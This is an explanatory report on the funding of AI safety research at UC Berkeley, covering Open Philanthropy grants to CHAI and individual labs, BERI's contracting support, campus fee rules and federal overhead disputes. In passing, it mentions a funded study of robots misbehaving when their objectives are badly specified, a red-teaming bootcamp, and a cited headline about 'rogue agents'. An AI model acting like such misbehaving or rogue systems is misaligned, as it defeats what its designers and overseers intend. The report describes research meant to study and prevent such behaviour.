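# Who pays for AI safety research at Berkeley: Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and company members

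## The research groups and the kinds of money they receive

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm as they become more capable. It includes alignment research, or work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Several groups at the University of California, Berkeley work on AI safety. Their main private funders have been the foundation Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025; a small charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI); and companies that buy membership in a campus AI lab. Federal agencies and other charities have also contributed.

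### An umbrella lab, a center and two professors' groups

The largest group is Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR), an umbrella lab for many of the university's AI professors and students. It has over two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students, according to an undated profile, Robohub's *BAIR Blog*. They work on computer vision, language, planning, robotics and general machine learning, and "human-compatible AI" is one of several themes that cut across those areas. Most of their work is not safety research, but BAIR (2026) listed AI safety among the fields of that year's doctoral graduates, along with robotics, generative modeling and AI for healthcare.

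The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) is smaller and has a single purpose. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, led it at its launch in 2016. CHAI's *About* page describes it as a "multi-institution research group based at UC Berkeley". Open Philanthropy named seven founding faculty besides Russell: three at Berkeley (Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths), two at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan. CHAI's *People* page also lists one of the Michigan professors, Satinder Singh Baveja, among its faculty.

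Individual professors run their own groups below these bodies. Dragan founded InterACT, a lab that studies AI agents and robots that work with and around people. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of statistics, leads a group working on machine learning and its safety. Such a group includes only the professor's own students, postdocs and collaborators, and the professor raises its money.

One person can belong to all of these structures, which makes the funding easy to misread. Dragan runs InterACT, was a founding investigator of CHAI and helped to found BAIR. A donor could therefore support Dragan's students through a gift to InterACT or a grant to CHAI, and a company could support them through a BAIR membership. In each case the university is the legal recipient and holds the money for the purpose the funder named, so money for CHAI or for one professor is not BAIR funding, even if a BAIR member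 spends it. For example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its launch grant as an award to UC Berkeley to support the new center. BAIR had no part in that award, and CHAI's four founding faculty at Cornell and Michigan did not belong to BAIR, which brings together Berkeley researchers.

### What the money buys and who decides

Salaries are the basic cost. Doctoral students need stipends and tuition for several years. Postdocs, who have finished a doctorate and work on short contracts, cost more each. The department admits doctoral students, but a professor has to agree to supervise them and usually finds the money to pay them. Professors choose their postdocs themselves.

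A center also needs staff to run it. For example, Caroline Jeanmaire was CHAI's director of strategic research and partnerships from 2019 to 2021. The center's leaders make such appointments and decide which workshops to hold and which visitors to invite. BERI can take on some of the hiring, purchasing and administration from outside the university. Russell estimated in 2016 that CHAI could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year if fully funded, and roughly $7 million a year later on.

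Some funding comes as fellowships, which outside organizations award to particular students. Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), received one from a program for research on cooperative AI, according to the center's *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024).

Computing can work the same way. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety argues on its *Compute Cluster* page that the expense of experiments on large models keeps many academics out of advanced safety research. In response, it set up a free cluster of 80 A100 chips, a type Nvidia introduced in 2020, which researchers have to apply to use. Professors who rely on a donated cluster need its owner to approve their project first, while those with their own money can buy or rent computing for any project.

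### Gifts, sponsored grants and memberships

The university receives outside money in two legal forms, gifts and sponsored awards. Under the University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022), a gift is a voluntary contribution with a charitable motive. The funder gets no substantial benefit in return and keeps no control over the money. For a sponsored award, the university agrees to deliver something defined, or to carry out a set of activities, in return for the support.

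Money from the US federal government is always a sponsored award. So is money that comes with rights to the university's intellectual property, a say over how the university releases its results, or a request to test the funder's proprietary materials or software. If none of these conditions applies, campus officials consider less conclusive signs. A precise scope of work, a detailed technical report, line-item accounts, a fixed period and a duty to return unspent funds suggest a sponsored award. An irrevocable payment suggests a gift, even if the funder has named the general area of research.

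The university's classification of a payment doesn't depend on what the funder calls it. Private foundations call nearly all their payments "grants", including many that the university books as gifts, so a "grant" on a foundation's website may or may not be a gift in the university's records. A company may call a payment a gift but ask for deliverables that rule out that classification. University employees are not allowed to mislabel money to avoid a charge.

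A donor who makes a gift may still restrict it to particular activities, agree on a general budget for them and ask for progress reports. The donor may also make a non-binding pledge and pay later. Only money already transferred is irrevocable, so a professor who has hired students relying on a pledge depends on the donor choosing to pay. The university's rules on disclosing financial interests in private research sponsors apply to both gifts and sponsored awards.

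Companies use both forms. The Berkeley Corporate Engagement Network, a group of campus staff who deal with industry, lists gifts, sponsored or collaborative research, and industry consortium programs as ways for companies to take part in research. In a consortium or affiliate program, several companies join on the same terms. BAIR has one, the Open Research Commons, for joint research among students, faculty and company researchers. Membership is a commercial arrangement, not another legal category, so the university still has to classify the payment by its terms.

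### What is left of $1 million

The choice of form has a large effect on how much research the money buys, because Berkeley charges the two forms differently.

UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006), revised in July 2021 and due for review by June 2025, sets the fee rates for gifts. A research gift supports the research of named faculty or programs and requires no deliverables. Berkeley takes a single fee of 10.5% from it: 7.5% for the unit that administers the money, 2% for central research offices and 1% for funds that invest in future research. Berkeley charges 5% on other gifts, such as those for scholarships.

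Sponsored awards carry overhead, or "indirect costs". The University of California's *Indirect cost recovery* describes these as the shared expenses of research: grant administration, running laboratories, and depreciation and debt on buildings. Each campus negotiates a rate with the federal government. The university also applies its formulas to private sponsors, according to its *Background on Rate Agreements*, although some funders refuse to pay overhead. Berkeley's research rate is 60.5%, up from 50.4% in 2001–02. The *Contracts & Grants* page of the Lawrence Hall of Science, a Berkeley unit, cites an April 2024 agreement for the current rate. The University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025) lists the same rate and notes that an expired rate continues provisionally until the parties agree on a new one.

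The two percentages apply to different amounts. Berkeley deducts the gift fee from the whole gift, so a $1 million research gift leaves $895,000. Overhead goes on top of direct costs, meaning the salaries, travel, supplies and other items that a project itself uses. If every direct cost carries overhead and D is the amount available for them, then D + 0.605D = $1,000,000, and D is $1,000,000 ÷ 1.605, or about $623,000. (Taking 60.5% off the total, a common slip, would give only $395,000.)

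Some direct costs carry no overhead. Federal agreements calculate overhead on a base called modified total direct costs. *Facilities and Administrative Cost Rates*, from Concord University in West Virginia, excludes equipment from this base, along with all but the first $25,000 of each payment passed on to a partner institution. An AI group that buys servers therefore loses less to overhead than one that spends everything on salaries.

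| How the $1 million arrives | Charge | Amount taken | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research gift | 10.5% of the gift | $105,000 | $895,000 |
| Sponsored grant, overhead on all direct costs | 60.5% of direct costs | $376,947 | $623,053 |
| Sponsored grant that includes $200,000 of equipment | 60.5% of the other direct costs | $301,558 | $698,442 |

A sponsor who pays full overhead on everything would need to give about $1.44 million to fund as much research as a $1 million gift, so professors have a strong reason to prefer gifts. The university's costs are no lower, though, because a student on gift money uses the same offices and administrators as a student on a federal grant. If the 10.5% fee doesn't cover those costs, the university has to pay the difference from other income.

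### Russell's funding in 2016, and public money since

Before CHAI existed, Russell's research drew on both private and public sources. Open Philanthropy set out the approximate amounts in 2016, on a page that Berkeley staff reviewed before publication:

- $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies
- $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency
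- $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, spread over ten years.

The total is about $2.1 million, but the Leverhulme money came to only $150,000 a year, and Russell had committed most of the funds or was about to. DARPA, the only government source, supplied about 13% of the total. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided on its grant without waiting for the result because it expected a long delay and knew the competition was stiff. The sponsors listed on CHAI's website are Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a research institute within the University of California. None is a federal agency, though individual CHAI faculty may hold federal awards.

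No public figure separates federal spending on AI safety at Berkeley from federal spending on the rest of its computer science. The terms of federal research money did become uncertain in 2025 and 2026. The NSF tried to cap overhead at 15%, but a federal court struck the cap down on June 20, 2025, in a case the Regents of the University of California helped bring (Johnson, 2025, *UC Guidance for Proposal Submissions to Federal Agencies*, written for researchers at the Riverside campus). The Pentagon announced its own 15% cap for universities that month, and a court suspended it on July 18, according to the *Notice on Indirect Cost Rates for Assistance Awards* from the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The universities' association later won its case, and in August 2026 a judge ordered the government to pay its legal fees (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026, *US must pay university group's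 legal fees in case over Pentagon research*).

These were the two parts of the government Russell had looked to for money in 2016, since DARPA is part of the Pentagon. Under a 15% cap, a $1 million grant would leave about $870,000 for direct costs. The university would receive about $130,000 towards shared costs instead of $377,000, and it would have to find the difference elsewhere or cut back.

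On May 29, 2026, the White House budget office proposed broader changes to federal grant rules that would give political appointees a larger say in funding decisions and make it easier for the government to cancel existing grants. The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments, most of them hostile, according to *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines* (Sweet, 2026). A final rule could have come as early as October 1, but the rule was still a proposal on December 7, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) described warnings that it would undercut peer review.

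### How a funder can affect research without dictating results

Even without asking for a particular finding, a funder can influence a research group by choosing topics, choosing people or being hard to replace. Open Philanthropy's published reasons for backing CHAI's launch touch on all three.

Research topics are the most visible place where a funder might influence a group. Open Philanthropy listed subjects the center might work on, including inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what people value from how they behave) and the structure of human value systems. The wording left the choice to the center, and the list may simply record what the researchers had already planned. A change in a group's subjects after the money arrived would be more useful evidence. Even without such a change, the funder may still have changed the field, because a funded subject attracts students whom an equally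 good unfunded one does not.

A funder's influence over which people are supported is harder to see in a grant agreement. Open Philanthropy wrote that supporting Russell's work "in general" was likely to do good, and that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks that concerned it. Such support gives the professor great day-to-day freedom, but it also helps determine which professors can take on students, and so whose approach the next generation learns. The funder's influence here depends on whether the university, the professor or the funder chooses the people.

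Researchers who depend on one funder have reason to avoid displeasing it, even if it never interferes and whatever the agreement allows. Open Philanthropy was aware of no other funder likely to give the center substantial support in the near future, and Russell did not plan to announce a center without it. The pressure depends on the funder's share of the budget, how long the present money will last and whether anyone else would step in. An irrevocable gift protects what the university has already received, but not the group when it needs a renewal. If federal grants become easier to cancel, a group that wants to turn down a private funder will be less able to fall back on them.

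## Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI, Steinhardt and other Berkeley researchers

Open Philanthropy's public grants to Berkeley's AI safety researchers total about $27.1 million between August 2016 and June 2025. CHAI received $17.7 million, Steinhardt's group $3.9 million, and a dozen smaller projects the rest. These figures exclude Open Philanthropy's grants to BERI for work with Berkeley labs. Open Philanthropy investigates proposals and recommends grants, and a second foundation, Good Ventures, pays out many of them.

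### The 2016 grant that launched CHAI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. It had already talked with Russell several times about supporting his work, and after it made AI risk a major priority for 2016, they began discussing a new academic center. The foundation therefore seems to have been involved in planning the center from early on.

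Open Philanthropy's main argument for the center was that it would help the field grow, not that it would produce any particular result. A center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and would let people already committed to the subject spend more time on it. A well-funded center at a major university would also help establish the work as a normal part of machine learning. The foundation was studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and had the impression that the successful ones had very often funded academic centers. This is weak evidence, because it leaves out the funded centers that never produced a field.

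Russell was the other reason for the grant. He shared the foundation's concerns about AI risk, communicated effectively and had a good reputation among AI researchers. His standing helped make the subject respectable, more than a less established leader's would have.

The grant averaged $1.11 million a year, which was between 56% and 74% of what Russell thought the center could spend in its first year and less than a sixth of the $7 million a year he foresaw later. Open Philanthropy made the grant long-term because it thought secure funding would help Russell recruit.

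The foundation may have chosen round sums for research and added enough to cover a university fee, though it hasn't explained the figures. After a 10% deduction, $5,555,550 leaves almost exactly $5 million, and the $1,111,000 that Steinhardt's group later received leaves almost exactly $1 million.

### How the foundation's forecast turned out

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation that at least one of the foundation's technical advisers considered reasonably good. Outside estimates put CHAI's spending at about $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019, so it probably reached the spending target about a year late.

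Most of the evidence on CHAI's reputation comes from people and organizations with ties to Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation written for donors, cites Daniel Dewey's view that there was some evidence that CHAI was helping the technical safety field grow. Dewey worked for Open Philanthropy and investigated several of its Berkeley grants. Founders Pledge also relied on research by the foundation's current and former staff, and disclosed that the foundation had given it unrelated grants. The forecast was only about the opinions of the foundation's advisers, so Dewey's view is relevant to it but isn't independent evidence of CHAI's quality. Decisions by outsiders are better evidence. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted three CHAI papers on safety, and CHAI alumni took positions at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind.

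The 50% forecast shows how much risk the foundation accepted. It committed five years of funding even though it thought CHAI was at least as likely to miss these fairly modest goals as to meet them. One outcome can't show whether the forecast was well judged.

### The renewal, and what followed it

In November 2019 the foundation added $200,000 over two years for research by CHAI's graduate students and postdocs. In January 2021 it renewed its support for five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The renewal grant is now worth $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year, more than double the annual rate of the launch grant. The three grants total $17,710,796.

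Open Philanthropy changed the renewal's amount in April 2024. The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI at just over $17.1 million as of June 2022. If that figure covers the same three grants, the change added roughly $600,000.

Open Philanthropy explained the renewal in a few sentences, saying that more money and a multi-year commitment would let CHAI expand its research and student training. It published no new forecast or budget with the grant and no assessment of the first five years. Outsiders can therefore examine the reasons for the first $5.6 million much more closely than those for the next $12 million.

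CHAI's activities give some idea of what the money bought. In the 2020–21 academic year it funded and trained 25 to 30 doctoral students, according to Founders Pledge, and it usually hosted about seven interns a year. Its May 2019 workshop had 85 attendees and cost an estimated $1,000 per person. These numbers fit the foundation's aim of bringing more people into the field, although some of these people would surely have worked on AI safety anyway.

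The renewal's term ended around January 2026, and no successor grant is public. Open Philanthropy's list of its Berkeley grants, as of November 2025, contains nothing for CHAI after 2021. But the list is incomplete, since it omits a June 2025 grant to another Berkeley professor, Emma Pierson, which Good Ventures published.

CHAI may also still be using its 2021 grant after the grant's formal end. Outsiders estimated that it spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic limited its spending. At the end of 2021 it had about $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for six years at the $1.75 million it planned to spend in 2022.

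No current budget for CHAI is public. The latest annual report on its website in August 2026 was Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), which covers the year to May 2023. It attributes CHAI's support to "gifts from independent donors" without giving amounts. That year, CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers and four students finished doctorates. CHAI also held its first government-funded workshop, with money from the National Science Foundation, six years after it opened.

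### Steinhardt's group: from students to computing

Steinhardt's first large grant came in December 2019. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records it as $1,111,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy intended the money for students working on robustness (reliable behavior under unfamiliar or hostile conditions), value learning (inferring what people want), and ways of combining different people's preferences. The grant also allowed work in other areas of machine learning.

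Two smaller grants followed, one of $100,000 for the lab's operations and one of $53,983, in the second half of 2021, to help Steinhardt develop a course. The foundation filed the course grant under forecasting rather than AI risk.

In May 2025 the foundation recommended $2,587,634 over three years for computing, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. This is about twice the earlier grants to Steinhardt combined. It averages about $863,000 a year, compared with $370,000 a year for the students in 2019.

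The two grants paid for different things, so they don't prove that the lab now spends more on computing than on people, and students' stipends must still come from somewhere else. But computing had become expensive enough to need its own grant. Safety researchers who study how large models behave have to run them many times, and training or altering the models takes even more computing. Many donors could afford to support a statistics group when it needed little beyond salaries and ordinary computers, but far fewer can add more than $800,000 a year for computing.

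The lab can choose which safety experiments to run, unlike the users of a donated cluster, but it depends more on a funder of this size. If the money stopped, the students might keep their places but lose the means to do this kind of research.

### The other Berkeley grants

The foundation has also supported Berkeley researchers through grants separate from those to CHAI and Steinhardt. Where the foundation gave no date, the table uses the grant's position in the foundation's list, which runs from newest to oldest.

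| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | $1,450,016 | Four-year project on robots with badly specified goals |
| November 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar | $1,145,000 | Generative models for robustness and interpretability |
| First half of 2021 | Dawn Song | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| First half of 2021 | David Wagner | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness |
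| 2021 | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $25,000 | AI standards |
| Second half of 2021 | Aditi Raghunathan | $87,829 | Adversarial robustness |
| 2022 | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $20,000 | AI standards |
| October 2023 | Wesley Holliday | $26,000 | Workshop on social choice theory and alignment |
| 2024 or early 2025 | Koushik Sen | $739,866 | Software engineering benchmark |
| 2024 or early 2025 | Andrew Reddie | $100,000 | Red-teaming bootcamp in summer 2025 |
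| February 2025 | InterACT | $775,000 | Support for Dragan's lab |
| June 2025 | Emma Pierson | $499,597 | Study of how AI models behave |

The 2017 project is the clearest example of the foundation paying for professors' time. Levine and Dragan were each to spend about 20% of their time on it, with help from four graduate students, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. They planned to study how a robot can misbehave, subtly or openly, when its designers specify its objective badly. The foundation wanted to encourage leading researchers to work on alignment and to bring younger researchers into the field.

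Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* describes grants to Abbeel and Tamar that paid for doctoral students and summer undergraduates. The research was on generative models, which learn to produce data such as images, and aimed to make AI systems more reliable and their decisions easier to understand. Song, Wagner and Raghunathan worked on adversarial robustness, the ability of a system to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. Computer security researchers study the same problem for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, so these grants supported work well within the mainstream.

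Most later grants had a narrower purpose. Sen's benchmark measures how well AI systems do software engineering. This is mainly a test of capability rather than safety, but the foundation filed the grant under risks from advanced AI. Reddie's bootcamp taught red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Holliday's workshop brought together experts on alignment and on the mathematics of collective choice, as Longterm Wiki's *University of California, Berkeley — AI Alignment Workshop* records.

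Pierson's project builds on earlier work that used sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding recognizable features in data, to identify what in a Yelp review predicts its star rating. A language model then turned those features into hypotheses that people could test. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* describes the new question of whether the same method can identify what in some prompts causes AI models to give harmful answers.

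InterACT's $775,000 grant supported the lab as a whole. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* dates it to February 2025. A companion grant of $59,400 to BERI supported the same lab.

### Berkeley's small share of a much larger budget

The foundation's spending has grown much faster than its support for Berkeley. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The three Berkeley grants that clearly date from 2025, for InterACT, Steinhardt's computing and Pierson, total $3.9 million, or about 1% of the $351 million.

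Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, nearly six times as much as all the Berkeley grants together. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires (2026) reported. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

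Resolution contrasted its plans with research at "academic speed" and promised pay well above academic levels. That could make it harder for Berkeley to keep researchers who work on similar problems. Some of the money may still reach other groups, because the base includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on, partly for alignment research elsewhere.

There is no public record of a 2026 grant from Coefficient Giving directly to Berkeley's AI safety researchers. The foundation still funds university research, however. In December 2025 it gave a team from two Canadian universities, Waterloo and Carleton, $412,500 over two years to make systems of AI agents safer, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

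### Dependence on one foundation

CHAI depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, although grants to Berkeley are a small part of the foundation's budget. By June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CHAI just under $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds had given a little more than $120,000, according to the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the total from these three funders. Its share falls to about 86% if the total includes the money that Russell held from the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust in 2016.

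Such a funder's opinions can affect a whole field. The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving believes that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and the foundation has a team planning for that. Other teams hedge across different timelines. If researchers who expect slower progress, or who worry about other harms, find it harder to get money, agreement among AI safety researchers will partly reflect which of them had the funding to stay in the field.

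Russell was already worried about AI risk before the money came. He co-authored an open letter on research priorities for beneficial AI in 2015, and in July of that year *Science* ran an article about him called "Fears of an AI pioneer". One of CHAI's best-known ideas is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine helps a person while still learning what that person wants. The paper on it dates from June 2016, two months before the award. Russell therefore didn't form his opinions because of the grant, but it gave him a larger institution and more students to develop them than he would otherwise have had.

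This defense is weaker for professors the foundation hoped to draw into alignment research. The foundation said it supported Levine and Dragan in order to influence what leading researchers worked on, although the two were free to change the project's focus during the four years.

CHAI's research has gone beyond the topics that Open Philanthropy listed in 2016, which were mostly about human values and how machines might learn them. By 2023, Russell reported work on cooperation among several agents, the social effects of AI, and recommender systems, which choose what people see online. CHAI researchers also beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that no human player would fall for. Some of this work concerns harms that already exist rather than the future catastrophes that the foundation worries about most. This is good evidence that the foundation didn't hold CHAI to its original list,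 at least during a five-year term.

CHAI also has more potential funders than it did in 2016. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit co-founded by the CHAI graduate Adam Gleave, obtained over $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). One of them, Schmidt Sciences, supports basic technical research on the risks of advanced AI, according to its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. But Coefficient Giving was also among FAR.AI's main supporters, so a group can add funders while still taking money from the largest one. The AI company OpenAI is another new funder, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a global fund. Researchers who take company money to depend less on a foundation may end up studying their new funder's products.

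### The foundation's ties to technology companies

Open Philanthropy has directed roughly $7 billion since 2014, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now develops AI. The foundation also gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy sat on OpenAI's board until 2021.

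Donors who own shares in AI companies may create a new tie between those companies and safety funding. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI are both public. TNW argued that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI would then rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. Berger denied that the foundation belongs to one of them: "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." The concern is about future money, and all the Berkeley grants in the table predate it.

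The Facebook connection allows a more direct test, because CHAI has criticized the kind of product that produced the fortune. Russell wrote in 2023 that recommender systems were already causing preventable harm. That year Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, helped write a Supreme Court brief arguing that platforms should be liable if they contribute to harmful effects, whatever type of algorithm they use. CHAI was then in the third year of its renewed grant, and the foundation increased the grant the following April.

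## How the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supports the labs

Donors fund some AI safety research at Berkeley through BERI, so the money never enters the university's accounts. BERI hires people and buys things for university research groups without charging the groups. Its mission is to reduce existential risks, or threats to humanity's long-term survival. Open Philanthropy has granted about $3.5 million for BERI's work with CHAI, on top of the $17.7 million it gave CHAI directly.

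### Why a research center needed an outside charity

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, founded BERI, which incorporated in February 2017. Universities have procedures for hiring, purchasing and staffing events, and these can take too long to be worth following for a small job. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* that it had the impression academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. A separate charity could act faster and serve several universities. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* cites both advantages in explaining an early grant to BERI of $14,838, out of the $50,000 Critch had requested.

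BERI also argued in its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy that young academics gain little from tidying up software or preparing it for others to use, because they advance mainly by publishing. A contractor who wants a job in industry may be glad to have such work to show an employer.

### How a request becomes a finished job

Under the plan in the proposal, a researcher brings BERI a specific need, and the two discuss whether BERI can meet it. BERI's executive director consults advisers, then considers how much good the help would do and whether someone else would provide it anyway. If the director approves, BERI looks for a contractor and usually tries the person out on small projects for about two months before offering larger ones. The contractor works with the researchers, while BERI handles pay and legal compliance.

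BERI's early support for the labs included help with CHAI's first workshop, in 2017. CHAI arranged the workshop at short notice and partly outside office hours, when university staff weren't available to set it up, so BERI hired an event coordinator who could be there. Russell's assistant at the university wrote that a regular partner who knew Berkeley's contacts and policies could keep filling such gaps.

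BERI also took over maintaining CHAI's website from Smitha Milli, an incoming doctoral student who had built it. BERI lent CHAI a web developer while CHAI tried to hire its own through the university. Anyone at CHAI could email changes to the developer, who usually made them the same day. Milli said this freed up attention for learning about AI safety.

BERI picked these examples for a funding application, so they probably show its work at its best. The jobs are modest, and their value depends on how much research time they freed. BERI planned to track the time saved, the requests it received and its reasons for accepting or refusing them, but to share the results only with funders. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often it turned a lab down, or why.

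### Open Philanthropy's grants through BERI

Open Philanthropy's first grant to BERI, in July 2017, was for $403,890, the full amount of BERI's main request. Of this 18-month budget, $162,490 was for BERI's core operations, including a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a contract writer. The other $241,400 was for contractors working with CHAI. BERI's first priority among these was a machine learning engineer to release CHAI's software, reproduce published results and turn theoretical algorithms into working code. The planned contractors also included an illustrator, a typesetter and an event coordinator.

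BERI's core budget was 67 cents per dollar of contractor costs, slightly more than Berkeley's current overhead rate of 60.5%. But BERI was still setting itself up, and it also asked for $245,810 to hire contractors for further work, which would have lowered the ratio to about 33 cents with the same core budget. BERI was cheap for the labs because donors paid its running costs, but it needed more clients to be cheap for donors as well.

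Four more grants for CHAI followed:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core operations and contractors for CHAI |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine learning researchers and two years of other support |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
| After February 2022 | $1,050,000 | Interns' stipends, software and computing |

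Open Philanthropy paid for the engineers after conversations with professors and students convinced it that engineering help could let CHAI make more progress. Good Ventures describes the November 2019 grant as continued support for the same collaboration. The page on the cluster grant gives no date, but Open Philanthropy refers to its "February 2022 support" in its announcement of the intern grant. The intern grant was initially $500,000 over two years, and Open Philanthropy had raised it to $1,050,000 by May 2025. Including that increase, the five grants total $3,535,050.

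With these grants, BERI did much more than odd jobs, since engineers, interns and a computing cluster contribute directly to research. Losing them would harm CHAI more than losing a web developer. Open Philanthropy relied on BERI to buy the cluster's computing resources and hire its administrator. The foundation later gave money for Steinhardt's computing directly to the university, so it doesn't always use BERI for such purchases.

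No known grant to BERI names Steinhardt's group. BERI could still have helped the group from its general funds, which included $100,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. InterACT had its own $59,400 grant.

BERI has been a bigger channel for policy research at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $713,000 to develop ways of managing AI risks and to analyze AI standards, and gave the center a separate grant for related work. The foundation's two earlier grants directly to the center for AI standards totaled $45,000, so a list of grants to the university alone would miss most of this money.

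### Tallinn and the other donors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was BERI's largest donor in its early years. By July 2022 he had given more than $7 million, compared with more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum. BERI had only about $50,000 available when it applied to Open Philanthropy in 2017. It finished that year with net assets of $7.6 million, according to Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on the charity's tax filing. Much of this was probably Tallinn's money for BERI to pass on, since BERI was then using his donations to make grants to other organizations.

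Tallinn now gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications and has a changing group of assessors recommend grants to donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these grants connected with CHAI:

| Round | Purpose | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2020 | CHAI | $779,000 | UC Berkeley Foundation |
| Second half of 2020 | BERI | $247,000 | BERI |
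| First half of 2021 | Critch's work at CHAI | $898,000 | UC Berkeley Foundation |
| Second half of 2021 | BERI's work with CHAI | $498,000 | BERI |
| Second half of 2022 | BERI's work with CHAI | $168,000 | BERI |
| First half of 2023 | BERI's work with CHAI | $631,000 | BERI |

The total is about $3.2 million, all from Tallinn except $250,000 that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave in 2021. CHAI (2020) reported the first grant as $799,000, $20,000 more than the fund lists. It also said BERI's $247,000 was for work with CHAI, while the fund calls it general support.

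This money makes CHAI look a little less dependent on Open Philanthropy than Open Philanthropy's direct grants suggest. Open Philanthropy has provided about $21.2 million, including grants through BERI, or 87% of the combined total from it and the fund. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* page also lists support for BERI's work with CHAI but gives no amount.

The donors also overlap. Tallinn has given to the Future of Life Institute through the fund, including $347,000 in the second half of 2020. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of money for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), joined Tallinn as a donor in the fund's main round. Moskovitz's share of that year's general support for BERI was $328,000, and Tallinn's was $221,000. A lab that applies to the fund to depend less on Coefficient Giving may now still receive Moskovitz's money.

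### What the collaborators said

In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people it had helped, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied anonymously. On average, they estimated that 35% of their BERI-assisted projects would not have happened without BERI. They thought another 54% would have gone ahead, but more slowly or with more of their own time and effort. That leaves about 11% for which BERI made little difference. Only one of the 23 people who answered the question thought BERI had made any projects slower or harder.

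BERI ran the survey itself and favored people it had helped recently, including 47 in 2021. More than half of those it asked didn't reply, and those who did were guessing what would have happened without a free service they presumably wanted to keep.

The averages also give every respondent equal weight, regardless of how many projects they had. Suppose one researcher had a single project that depended entirely on BERI, and another had nine that didn't depend on it at all. BERI's method would put the share of dependent projects at 50%, when the true figure would be 10%. BERI acknowledged this problem in a footnote.

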